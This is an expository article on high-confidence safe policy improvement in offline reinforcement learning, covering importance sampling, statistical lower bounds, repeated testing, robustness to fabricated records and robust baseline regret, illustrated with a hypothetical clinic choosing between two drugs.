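# High-confidence safe policy improvement over a human behavior policy

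## Improving on recorded decisions without trying the new policy first

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions. Usually, somebody already makes the decisions (doctors treat patients, a company picks advertisements for its website) and has recorded what they did and how it turned out. From that record alone, an algorithm has to produce a new policy, or way of deciding, that does no worse than the old one with a probability the user picks beforehand. Nobody tries the new policy first, because the trial itself could cause harm.

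### The setting

At each step of a decision problem there is a *state* (a patient's symptoms and test results, say), an *action* (a treatment) and a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. The action also influences the next state. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of decisions from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

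G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Quicker routes therefore score a little higher. A policy's *performance*, ρ(π), is its expected return, the average over infinitely many episodes. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

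Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is awkward in a hospital. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) remark in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient even with a fully trained policy, and that using a partially trained one is out of the question. Offline reinforcement learning avoids trial and error by learning only from a fixed data set. The policy that produced the data is called the *behavior policy*. In safe policy improvement, it is also the *baseline*, whose performance the new policy must at least match.

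In a hypothetical clinic, clinicians treated 1,000 patients for the same illness. They chose each patient's drug at random, giving drug A with probability 0.8 and drug B with probability 0.2. Some patients recovered and a few had a bleed.

| | Patients | Recovered | Bled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 800 | 600 (75%) | 8 (1%) |
| Drug B | 200 | 170 (85%) | 4 (2%) |
| Baseline (both) | 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 12 (1.2%) |

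Each patient gets one decision, so there are no later states. Murphy calls such one-step problems "bandits" and lists clinical trials among their uses. Let the reward be 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise. Performance is then the recovery rate, which is 77% for the baseline. The log also records bleeds, but they don't affect the reward. Because the clinicians chose at random, the two groups of patients differ only by chance and by the drug they took. Most real records lack this randomization.

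### Why the best-looking policy can disappoint

The obvious plan is to estimate the environment from the recorded data, then use the policy that performs best in that estimate. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) call this "Basic RL" in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. In the clinic, it yields "always B", a defensible answer given that it rests on data from 200 patients.

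But suppose the clinicians had also tried a drug C on three patients, and all three had recovered. C's recorded rate is 100%, so Basic RL now prescribes C to everyone. Yet a drug that cures only 60% of patients, far fewer than the baseline, will produce three recoveries out of three about one time in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). If the clinicians had tried ten such drugs on three patients each, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one had a perfect record. Choosing the drug with the highest estimate therefore tends to favor drugs whose few patients happened to do well.

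Longer episodes make the problem worse. A new policy takes different actions, which lead to different states, and the data may contain little about either. Levine and colleagues call this *distributional shift* and treat it as the central difficulty of offline learning. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that value estimates for rarely recorded actions rely on extrapolation, and that errors spread because the algorithm computes the value of each step from its estimate for the next. A bad policy can also stay in use for years before the user finds out. Laroche and colleagues give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment can take several years to appear.

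### The guarantee

What users would like, then, is some assurance before they switch. In the form that Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give it, the assurance is

Pr( ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Both performances are the true values in the real environment, and nobody can observe either one directly. The number δ (delta) is the largest admissible probability that the algorithm returns a policy that falls short of the promised performance; 0.05 is a common choice. The number ζ (zeta) is slack, in the same unit as the return. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) calls it the admissible performance loss.

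Whether a given slack ζ is small depends on how much the available policies differ in performance, and a value that sounds modest can make the guarantee meaningless. In the clinic example, if the recorded rates are the true ones and ζ = 0.02, a policy with 75% recovery satisfies the guarantee. "Always A" has exactly that rate and is the worst policy possible with these two drugs, so an algorithm could return it every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

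The user often doesn't choose ζ, either. Engelen and colleagues note that in practice people fix δ and a minimum number of observations per action, then compute the possible loss. A reader who sees "with 95% confidence" in such a paper therefore also needs the size of ζ to interpret the claim.

The guarantee can take two other forms. With ζ = 0, the new policy must perform at least as well as the baseline. Alternatively, the user can replace the baseline with a fixed floor, requiring ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ_min, as *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) does. *Lecture 15* (Brunskill, 2019) presents both as versions of one definition, but their requirements can be quite different. A floor of 70% would let the clinic's recovery rate fall by seven points, while a floor of 80% would require it to rise. If the log's rates are right, the best available policy reaches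 85%, so no policy can meet a floor of 90% and the only correct output is no policy.

Setting the floor at the baseline's own record, 77%, does not make the two forms quite equivalent, because 77% is itself an estimate. With 1,000 patients its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the clinicians' true recovery rate could easily be 75% or 79%. Laroche and colleagues distinguish their method from earlier ones by its assumptions. Earlier methods assume that the baseline's performance is known, while theirs assumes access to the baseline policy itself, including its probabilities for each action. They argue that theirs is the more natural assumption when the aim is to improve an existing policy. That is plausible for software but less obvious for a clinician, since few people could write down their own action probabilities.

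### What the probability ranges over

The guarantee concerns average performance, so 1 − δ is not the share of future patients who will do well, or who will do better than they would have under the old policy. In the clinic example, a new policy with a true recovery rate of 80% meets the guarantee even though one patient in five stays ill and some of those patients would have recovered on the other drug.

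The probability is over the random draw of the data set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that set out much of this framework, treats the required level of performance and δ as fixed. The recorded episodes are random, so the policy that the algorithm computes from them is random too. If a great many copies of the clinic each treated their own 1,000 patients in the same way, chance would give each a slightly different log. If the algorithm ran once on each log, it would return a policy worse than the guarantee allows in at most 5% of the clinics.

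In the actual clinic, the new policy either is good enough or it isn't. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who computes from old data that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound on a new policy's performance. The researcher may report that, but may not tell the boss that the performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because nothing in that statement is random once the data are in.

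If no candidate passes the check, Thomas's algorithms return No Solution Found, and the baseline stays in use. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee is that the algorithm will return either a good policy or none with 95% confidence. This does not mean that a policy it has returned is good with 95% confidence. For example, an algorithm that returns No Solution Found for 96 logs out of 100 and a terrible policy for the other four satisfies the guarantee, although every policy it returns is bad. An algorithm that always returns No Solution Found is also safe by this definition but useless, so papers in this field also report how often their methods return an improvement.

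All of that is the *frequentist* reading of δ, which assumes one true environment and imagines many data sets. The *Bayesian* reading takes the data set as fixed and assigns probabilities to the environments that might have produced it, based on the data and a prior belief. Laroche and colleagues write their criterion this way and describe their own bounds as Bayesian, in contrast to the frequentist bounds of methods that reweight old episodes. Under the Bayesian reading, one can make the statement that Thomas forbids. If one starts out believing that every recovery rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for each drug, the clinic's log gives a probability of about 99.9% that "always B" has a higher recovery rate than the baseline. Someone with a different prior would get a different probability. The literature does not always keep the two readings separate. Galesloot and colleagues present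 the same family of methods with a guarantee about a single true environment and derive it from concentration inequalities, which is frequentist reasoning, so a method's proof is a more reliable guide to which reading applies than its label.

Both readings require the future to resemble the past. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a drug after the record ends. The old data will then overstate how well the drug works, and δ does not account for that error.

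### Copying the baseline and departing from it

Imitating recorded decisions is easier than improving on them. *Behavioral cloning* fits a model to the recorded states and actions, then uses it to act as the recorded people did. In the clinic, a clone would prescribe A four times in five and get 77% recovery. Cloning needs no reward data, but it is designed only to match the recorded people's performance.

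Even matching the human policy gets hard over many steps. Levine and colleagues consider a clone that learns from perfect examples and errs with probability ε on states like those in its data. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the clone could also gather correct examples from the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow with Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the two bounds are 10 and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constants. The first is larger because one mistake takes the clone into situations it has never seen, where its low error rate no longer applies and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

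*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the aim of improvement as finding and exploiting the good parts of the behavior policy, which for the clinic means moving patients from A to B. A policy has to act differently from the record to do better than it, so offline learning comes down to "what if" questions, as Levine and colleagues put it. Here the question is what would have happened if the 800 patients on A had taken B, and the evidence comes from the 200 who did take B. The log has no evidence about a drug that nobody in the clinic ever prescribed, and no statistical method can supply it.

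Keeping the baseline can't violate a guarantee that compares the new policy with the baseline, so only departures need to be justified. The methods differ mainly in how they decide whether a departure is justified. Some compute a confidence bound for the whole new policy from held-out data, and others copy the baseline wherever an action has too few observations.

### What "safe" means here

Thomas calls a new policy safe to deploy if, with high confidence, its expected return is at least as high as the current policy's. Most of the literature on safe policy improvement follows that usage. Laroche and colleagues concede that safety is "an overloaded term" in reinforcement learning, which other researchers apply to interrupting a running system or to exploring hazardous surroundings. Even within offline learning, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning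 using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use the word differently, for learning a policy that maximizes return while also satisfying separate safety constraints.

A policy can earn a higher return than the baseline and still do more harm. Galesloot and colleagues object that methods that fall back on the baseline assume it is safe, and guarantee approximate improvement over it without bounding how safe the resulting policy is. In the clinic, if the recorded rates hold, "always B" would raise recovery from 77% to 85% and pass any reasonable test of return, but it would also raise the number of bleeds from 12 to 20 per 1,000 patients. The reward could include a penalty for each bleed, but the result would then depend on the size of the penalty. With these rates, "always B" still beats the baseline unless the penalty for one bleed is at least the value of ten recoveries.

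## Testing a new policy on old data before it is used

High-confidence policy improvement, the algorithm Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, uses part of the record to look for a promising policy and the rest to test it. The test estimates the policy's performance from the old episodes, computes a lower bound with confidence 1 − δ, and compares that bound with the user's floor, ρ_min. In the clinic, the natural candidate is "always B" and the natural floor is 77%, the clinicians' recovery rate.

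### Reweighting old episodes

The old episodes were collected under the behavior policy, so their average return measures that policy. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each episode by the probability of its recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the behavior policy. "Always B" gives B with probability 1 and the clinicians gave it with probability 0.2, so every patient on B gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Patients on A get a weight of 0 because the new policy never gives A. The estimate is the average of weight times return. Of the 1,000 patients, 170 received B and recovered, so the estimate is 170 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.85.

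When an episode has several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s, and π_b is the behavior policy. A patient who received B at two visits in a row would have a weight of 25. The *importance-weighted return* is w × R, where R is the return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

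This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many logs equals the new policy's true performance. The reason is a cancellation. The probability of a whole episode is the policy's action probabilities multiplied by the environment's probabilities for each state and reward. The environment's part is the same under both policies, so it drops out of the ratio, and w equals P_new(episode) / P_b(episode). Summing over all possible episodes then gives

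E_b[wR] = Σ P_b × (P_new / P_b) × R = Σ P_new × R = ρ(π_new)

This requires only the two policies' action probabilities, not a model of the environment. The cancellation fails for episodes that the behavior policy could never produce, such as those with a drug that no clinician prescribed. These episodes are missing from the sum, and since R is never negative, the estimate is too low.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value on a single log. Suppose 220 patients had received B by chance instead of 200, and 85% of them had recovered as before. The estimate would be 187 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.935, although B works no better. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which here gives 935 / 1,100 = 0.85. This estimate varies less but is generally biased, so Thomas and colleagues use it to compare candidate policies and use ordinary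 importance sampling for the test.

### Three lower bounds

Importance-weighted returns tend to include many values near zero and a few large ones. Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to get a lower bound on the true mean of these returns.

The most cautious is a concentration inequality from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. It replaces every importance-weighted return above some cap c with c itself. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the real one. For n episodes whose capped values have variance s², the bound is

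average − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 ln(2/δ) s² / n)

The algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the data to choose the cap c, because a low cap discards real return and a high cap increases the two penalties. The bound holds for any distribution of returns, provided the episodes are independent and the environment stays the same.

Student's t-test gives a simpler bound, the average minus t × s/√n, where t is about 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. It assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. This is nearly true with enough episodes, but very uneven weights can greatly increase the number needed.

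The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") bootstrap does not assume a normal distribution. It draws 2,000 artificial samples from the data with replacement, computes the average of each, and takes a value near the bottom of those averages, adjusted for bias and skew. It relies on the sample resembling the population. Resampling cannot add rare episodes with enormous weights if they are missing from the log.

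Thomas and colleagues compared lower bounds from a concentration inequality, a t-test and the bootstrap on artificial data from a skewed distribution with a known mean, using between 20 and 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials. A 95% lower bound may exceed the true mean in up to 5% of trials. The concentration inequality's bound never exceeded it, because it was much lower than it needed to be. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with few samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. With a million trials in his dissertation, Thomas found the bootstrap's error rate slightly above 5%. The paper accordingly calls the algorithm "safe" only with the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" with the other two. It defends the semi-safe versions by arguing that the algorithm already assumes a perfectly stable environment, which is probably false, and that assuming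 normality may be minor by comparison.

### One candidate, one test

Suppose a user tests two policies on the same data and adopts whichever one passes. Each test passes a bad policy with probability at most δ, but the user can be misled by either test, so the overall risk can be as high as 2δ. With k policies, it can reach kδ. If 20 policies all fall just short of the floor and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This *multiple comparisons problem* is severe in policy search, because a computer can test thousands of policies.

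Thomas and colleagues therefore let only one policy take the test, on data that had no part in choosing it:

1. Put one fifth of the episodes in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. For each policy under consideration, use the search set to predict what lower bound the larger test set would give. Among the policies that look likely to pass, choose the one with the highest estimated performance. If none looks likely to pass, choose the one with the highest predicted bound.
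3. Compute the lower bound for that single candidate on the test set.
4. If the bound is at least ρ_min, return the candidate. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

Step 2 can use any search method. A poor one may miss an improvement, but the guarantee still holds because the test uses data the search did not use. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) uses the same split to limit a measure of harm, low blood sugar, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses it to constrain a language model.

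When data are scarce, the search tends to find a policy that looks very good on the search set and then fails the test. To counter this, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, where the new policy has share α. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm picks α by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on most of the search set and checking the result on the remainder.

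### "Always B" on the clinic's log

If the clinic had chosen "always B" before looking at its log, it would not need to search for a policy and could use all 1,000 patients for the test. The importance-weighted return is 5 for the 170 patients who recovered on B and 0 for the other 830. The average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 1.88, so the standard error is 1.88/√1,000, or 0.059. The t-test's lower bound is 0.85 − 1.645 × 0.059 ≈ 0.75. This is below the floor of 0.77, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

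With 4,000 patients in the same proportions, the standard error halves and the bound rises to 0.80, which passes. A clinic that did need to search would have to start with 5,000 patients to have 4,000 left for the test.

| Patients tested | Estimate | Lower bound, t-test | Lower bound, concentration inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The concentration inequality requires about 5,100 patients to put the lower bound above the floor, so it still fails with 4,000. The t-test requires about 1,500 but assumes normality, so avoiding that assumption more than triples the data required.

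The test fails at 1,000 patients, even though a Bayesian with a flat prior would be about 99.9% sure from the same log that B is better. The results differ because ordinary importance weighting also counts variation in the number of patients on B as noise, as in the example with 220 patients. Most of the standard error comes from this variation.

### The experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems, each with δ = 0.05 and the floor set to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. The first was a gridworld, a 4 × 4 board on which the learner must reach the opposite corner in as few steps as possible. The second was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The third used data from a Fortune 20 company, and the policy chose which advertisement to show each visitor to a website.

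On Mountain Car, the version using the concentration inequality never changed the policy with 50 episodes, but it produced improvements with 900. With cross-validation, 400 episodes were enough. The version using the t-test needed fewer episodes, and the one using the bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000 episodes, all three versions found an optimal policy.

The error rates were far below the permitted 5%, at zero on the gridworld and the advertising problem and under 0.6% on Mountain Car. This is good evidence that the tests are cautious, but not that they would stop 95% of bad policies in a harder setting. A mistake requires both a bad candidate and a test that passes it, so a search that mostly finds good candidates will produce few mistakes with almost any test. The advertising result also rests on only ten runs. A method that made a mistake in 20% of runs would still have about an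 11% chance of making none in ten.

The dissertation applies the cautious bound to a larger advertising example with plentiful data. The old policy's observed click rate was 0.432%. From 100,000 episodes, Thomas computed a 95% lower bound of 0.447% for a new policy whose actual rate was about 0.496%. The bound certified an improvement less than a quarter as large as the actual one.

### Using the test repeatedly

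A clinic that has adopted a new policy will collect data under it and may want to improve the policy again. Daedalus, Thomas and colleagues' repeated version of the method, keeps a list of every policy that has passed the test. It runs the one with the best estimated performance, adds the resulting episodes to the search and test sets, and looks for another candidate. After adding a new policy to the list, Daedalus discards the test data and starts collecting a new test set.

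Running the algorithm repeatedly helps because better policies generate more relevant data. With 200 episodes on Mountain Car, the one-off version reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it used the t-test or the bootstrap. The repeated version reached 0.7 to 0.86.

The risk of accepting a policy below the floor is at most δ in each round, but it also adds up over rounds. The 2015 paper wrongly put the chance of accepting at least one such policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, however large k was. After a reader, Dohyun P. Kim, pointed out the error, Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the old bound was 10% for any number of rounds, while the corrected bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, which is no guarantee at all. Thomas adds that the true risk may be lower.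 If the rounds were independent, it would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 40% after ten rounds, but the rounds share search data and nobody had shown that the formula still holds.

A user who wants a total risk of 5% over 20 rounds can set δ to 0.0025 in each. For "always B" with 4,000 patients, that lowers the t-test's bound from 0.80 to just under 0.77, so the policy no longer passes.

The experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that never discards its test data. Old test results then influence which policies it tests later, so the proof for Daedalus no longer applies. Thomas and colleagues expect this effect to be small compared with how conservative the concentration inequality is, which is reasonable but not proven.

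Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, built the test into a motion planner for self-driving cars. They used the bootstrap to compute the bound and the current policy's estimated performance as the floor. When other vehicles cut in suddenly, their planner's return was 44.7% higher than that of a planner trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each update still carries some risk of lowering performance, and with frequent updates this will probably happen eventually, though they describe the result as "monotonic performance enhancement".

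Repeated use can also leave the policy stuck near its starting point. In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) observe that estimates vary least for policies similar to the one that collected the data, which gives those policies a better chance of passing. They suggest running several different approved policies in each round. Similar policies don't always pass more easily, though. In the clinic, the estimate for giving B to half the patients has a standard error of 0.026, compared with 0.059 for "always B", but the expected gain is only three points instead of eight. This policy would need about 2,000 patients to pass, more than "always B" does.

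### The floor is an estimate too

The experiments treated the baseline's estimated performance as exact, and the clinic has done the same so far. If the true recovery rate under the clinicians is above the recorded 77%, a policy can legitimately pass the test and still be worse than the clinicians.

One fix is to use a high-confidence upper bound on the baseline's performance as the floor. To keep the total risk at 5%, the clinic can allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong. With 4,000 patients, the upper bound for the clinicians is then 0.783 and the lower bound for "always B" is 0.792, so the policy still narrowly passes.

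A neater fix is to estimate the difference between the two policies directly. Each patient contributes (w − 1)R, which is 4 for a recovery on B, −1 for a recovery on A and 0 otherwise. The average, 0.08, is the gain in recovery rate. The policy passes if the lower bound on this gain is above zero, and with 4,000 patients the t-test's bound is 0.033. The policy would need about 1,400 patients to pass, slightly fewer than with a fixed floor, and the clinic no longer has to treat the floor as known. *Δ-OPE* (2024) develops this approach for websites and recommends it because errors that affect both estimates in the same direction partly cancel.

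### Tighter bounds

Much of the work since 2015 has tried to get a higher lower bound from the same data. *Doubly robust* estimators start with a model's prediction of the outcome and use the importance weights only to correct the model's errors. In the clinic, the model can be as simple as one recovery rate per drug. The standard error for "always B" with 1,000 patients then falls from 0.059 to 0.025, and the lower bound rises to 0.81. "Always B" now passes on the same log where it failed before, because the estimate no longer varies with the number of patients who happened to get B. This bound relies on the estimate being approximately normally distributed.

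A betting method can avoid that assumption. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to importance-weighted returns from one-step decisions. Suppose a gambler suspects that a policy's performance is higher than some value ν. Before each case she bets a fraction b of her money, and each unit she bets pays back X/ν, where X is the importance-weighted return. If the true performance is ν or less, the game is at best fair, and the chance that her money ever grows to 1/δ times its starting amount is at most δ. So if her money grows 20-fold, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's performance is higher than ν.

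In the clinic, she tests ν = 0.77 with a stake of 2%. Each recovery on B increases her money by 11%, and every other case costs her 2%. After 4,000 patients in the usual proportions, 680 of them recoveries on B, she has about 45 times her starting money, which rules out 0.77. The lowest value she cannot rule out is about 0.78, so "always B" passes. The concentration inequality gave 0.76 on the same cases.

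The gambler has to fix her stake, or at least a rule for it, before seeing the test data, and 2% happens to be nearly ideal here. Ryu and colleagues avoid the choice by spreading the money over all possible fixed stakes. They prove that the resulting bound adapts to the variance of the data without tuning, and it beat existing methods in their experiments. On the clinic's 4,000 cases, however, the gambler's money would only about double with this method, and "always B" would fail. *STaR-Bets* (2025) makes a related criticism, that keeping up with the best fixed stake seems to be the wrong goal when the sample size is fixed. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses a simpler compromise in its policy-improvement test, averaging over a short list of stakes.

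Splitting the data into a search set and a test set also wastes some of it. When effects are small relative to the noise, the policy that looks best on the search set often fails on the test set, as Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) note in *SNPL*. Correcting for every policy in a large collection is no better, because the correction also covers policies that nobody would choose. *SNPL* instead uses all the data for both searching and testing. It adds noise to the selection so that no single record can influence the choice much, and the bounds then need only a modest correction. On data about which users of an app should receive text messages, it found acceptable policies up to 300% more often than the alternatives. The method covers one-step decisions with known action probabilities, and its better-performing version relies on large samples.

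*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also avoids splitting the data. It computes a lower bound for every candidate policy such that, with probability 1 − α, all the bounds hold at once, where α corresponds to δ. The user can then choose the policy with the highest bound without correcting that bound further. The method has to multiply the standard errors by a larger number than a bound for a single policy would need, but not much larger if the policies are similar, because their errors are then positively correlated. This method, too, needs the estimates to be approximately normal.

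### False records

All of these bounds depend on an accurate log. In the clinic example, five fabricated records of patients who took B and recovered would raise the t-test's bound on 1,000 cases from 0.75 to just over 0.77, enough for the policy to pass. False records can distort the bounds more in longer episodes, because the weights multiply. Over ten visits, a patient who received B every time would have a weight of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. Three fabricated records of such patients with good outcomes would outweigh the rest of a 1,000-case log, and "always B" would pass regardless of the drug's real effect.

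Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how many false episodes it takes for a bad policy to pass the safety test, using a gridworld and a simulator of type 1 diabetes. In each, they took a policy whose true performance was worse than the baseline's (0.145 against 0.218 in the diabetes simulation) and a log of 1,500 episodes, then added false episodes with the largest possible importance weight and a perfect return. The bad policy passed after 49 false episodes, about 3% of the log, with ordinary importance sampling, and after only one with weighted importance sampling. A single huge weight dominates the weighted average, and weighted estimates are precise enough that a small shift changes whether the policy passes.

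This can happen without malice. Ozisik and Thomas mention doctors' handwritten notes from intensive care, and suggest that a wrongly set insulin pump could produce 49 bad records in one morning.

Their remedy, Panacea, caps the importance weights. The user specifies k, the number of false records there might be, and α, the most those records may raise the bound, and a formula gives the cap. In the diabetes simulation with weighted importance sampling and α = 0.01, the number of false episodes needed rose from one to 65. With ordinary importance sampling and α = 0.1, no number they tried was enough.

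The cap also applies to genuine records. To keep five false records from raising the bound by more than one percentage point, the clinic needs a cap of about 2 under Panacea's formula for ordinary weights. That cap lowers the estimate for "always B" from 85% to 34%, and no amount of data could raise it above the floor. The user also has to know an upper limit on the number of false records, which is hard to determine for the kind of log that needs this protection.

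Small changes to genuine records can also cause large errors. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered 3–5% of the recorded states and produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best policy for an HIV treatment problem, and more than 100% on Mountain Car. Weighted importance sampling was among the more robust methods in their tests, but a single false episode was enough to defeat it in Ozisik and Thomas's tests, so which estimator is safer depends on the kind of error in the log.

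### Long episodes

Multiplying the weights limits the method even when every record is accurate. In the ten-visit clinic, the clinicians would give B at all ten visits to about one patient in ten million. A log of 1,000 patients would almost certainly include no such patient, so the estimate for "always B" would be zero.

Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the mean squared error of importance sampling can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ, where H is the number of decisions per episode, and that this growth is not limited to extreme examples. The number of episodes needed to reach a given accuracy can grow at the same rate. Weighted importance sampling can also take on the order of 2ᴴ episodes to reduce its error by even a constant. Adding twenty decisions per episode can therefore multiply the number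 of episodes needed by about a million.

The test usually errs on the side of caution. Most logs will miss the rare episodes with huge weights, so the estimate of the new policy's performance is too low and the result is No Solution Found. If one such episode does appear, it raises 1.645 times the standard error by more than it raises the average, so the t-test still fails. The user loses possible improvements but doesn't end up with a bad policy.

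Several methods try to reduce the variance caused by the weights. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, since later actions can't have affected it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this does not always reduce the variance for episodes of finite length. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) proposes leaving out the ratios from states where the choice of action hardly matters.

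Guo and colleagues propose comparing policies in larger units called *options*, which are small policies that run for several steps, such as "drive to the pickup point". If the old and new policies differ only in when they choose the same options, and each option lasts at least J steps, the worst-case growth falls from 2^H to 2^(H/J). In a simulated taxi problem with noisy observations, options of up to three steps cut the error by about a factor of ten.

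A new policy may change only some of the behavior policy's options. Wherever the two policies agree, the ratio is 1 and leaves the weight unchanged. If the new policy changes only one three-step option that occurs once per episode, the effective horizon is three steps, however long the episode lasts.

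## Keeping the baseline where data are thin

A test on held-out episodes accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, even if the log has thousands of records for one kind of patient and five for another. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider this a major limitation of the earlier methods. They want to use a new policy in the states where the data support it and keep the baseline everywhere else. To do that, they build a model of the environment that predicts what each action leads to in each state.

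### Plausible environments

The model is built by counting outcomes in the log, so the estimated probability of recovery on a drug is the recovery rate recorded for that drug. Basic RL treats such estimates as exact. A *robust* method also accounts for other environments that could reasonably have produced the same log.

To decide which environments those are, one needs a distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 2. If an action has k possible outcomes and the log records it N times, the chance that the estimate is at least e away from the truth is at most

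(2ᵏ − 2) × exp(−Ne²/2)

In the clinic there are two outcomes, recovery or not, so the chance is at most 2 exp(−Ne²/2). With a total risk of 5%, split evenly between the two drugs, e is 0.105 for drug A and 0.209 for drug B. The recovery rate can be off by up to half of e, because e also counts the equal error in the share of patients who stay ill. The range for the recovery rate is therefore about 70% to 80% for A and about 75% to 95% for B. Drug C from the earlier example, which cured all three of its patients, would have a range from under 20% to 100%.

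In a larger problem, any state might follow any other, so k is the number of states |S|. Petrik and colleagues divide δ among all pairs of a state and an action, and get

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) × ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

where |A| is the number of actions. The *plausible set*, Ξ (xi), contains every environment that stays within e(s, a) of the estimate for every pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment is one of them.

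### Comparing two policies in the same environment

Petrik and colleagues look for the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over M in Ξ of ( ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ) ]

where ρ(π, M) is the performance of policy π in environment M. For each candidate, one finds the plausible environment in which it compares worst with the baseline, and then chooses the candidate whose worst comparison is best. Since "regret" is a shortfall against some reference, they call this minimizing *robust baseline regret*.

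The solution is provably safe. The baseline is itself a candidate, and its difference from itself is zero in every environment, so the solution's worst-case difference can't be negative. If the true environment is in the plausible set, the true difference is at least as large as the worst-case one. The new policy is therefore no worse than the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ, and no slack is needed.

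Evaluating both policies in the same environment makes a real difference. Suppose the clinic has 4,000 patients in the usual proportions. The plausible range is then 72.4% to 77.6% for A and 79.8% to 90.2% for B. A more cautious test would compare the worst case for "always B", 79.8%, with the best case for the baseline, which is 0.8 × 77.6% + 0.2 × 90.2%, or 80.1%. "Always B" fails. But this comparison assumes that B cures 79.8% of patients under one policy and 90.2% under the other, which can't both be true. In any single environment, the gain from "always B" is 0.8 times the difference between the two drugs, and this is at least 1.7 percentage points throughout the plausible set. So "always B" is safe. (With 1,000 patients the two ranges overlap, and the best choice is to keep the baseline.)

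The gap between the two approaches can be arbitrarily large. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the new policy gets a reward of 1 at the first step and the baseline gets 0. Both then pass through the same poorly understood state, which gives a reward of either 10 or −10. Judging the policies separately compares the new policy's lowest possible total, −9, with the baseline's highest, 10. But the uncertain reward is the same for both policies, so the new policy is ahead by 1 in either case when they are judged together.

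The solution may have to be a randomized policy. Petrik and colleagues give a case with two plausible environments and two possible changes to the baseline. One change gains 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin flip guarantees an expected gain of one half.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

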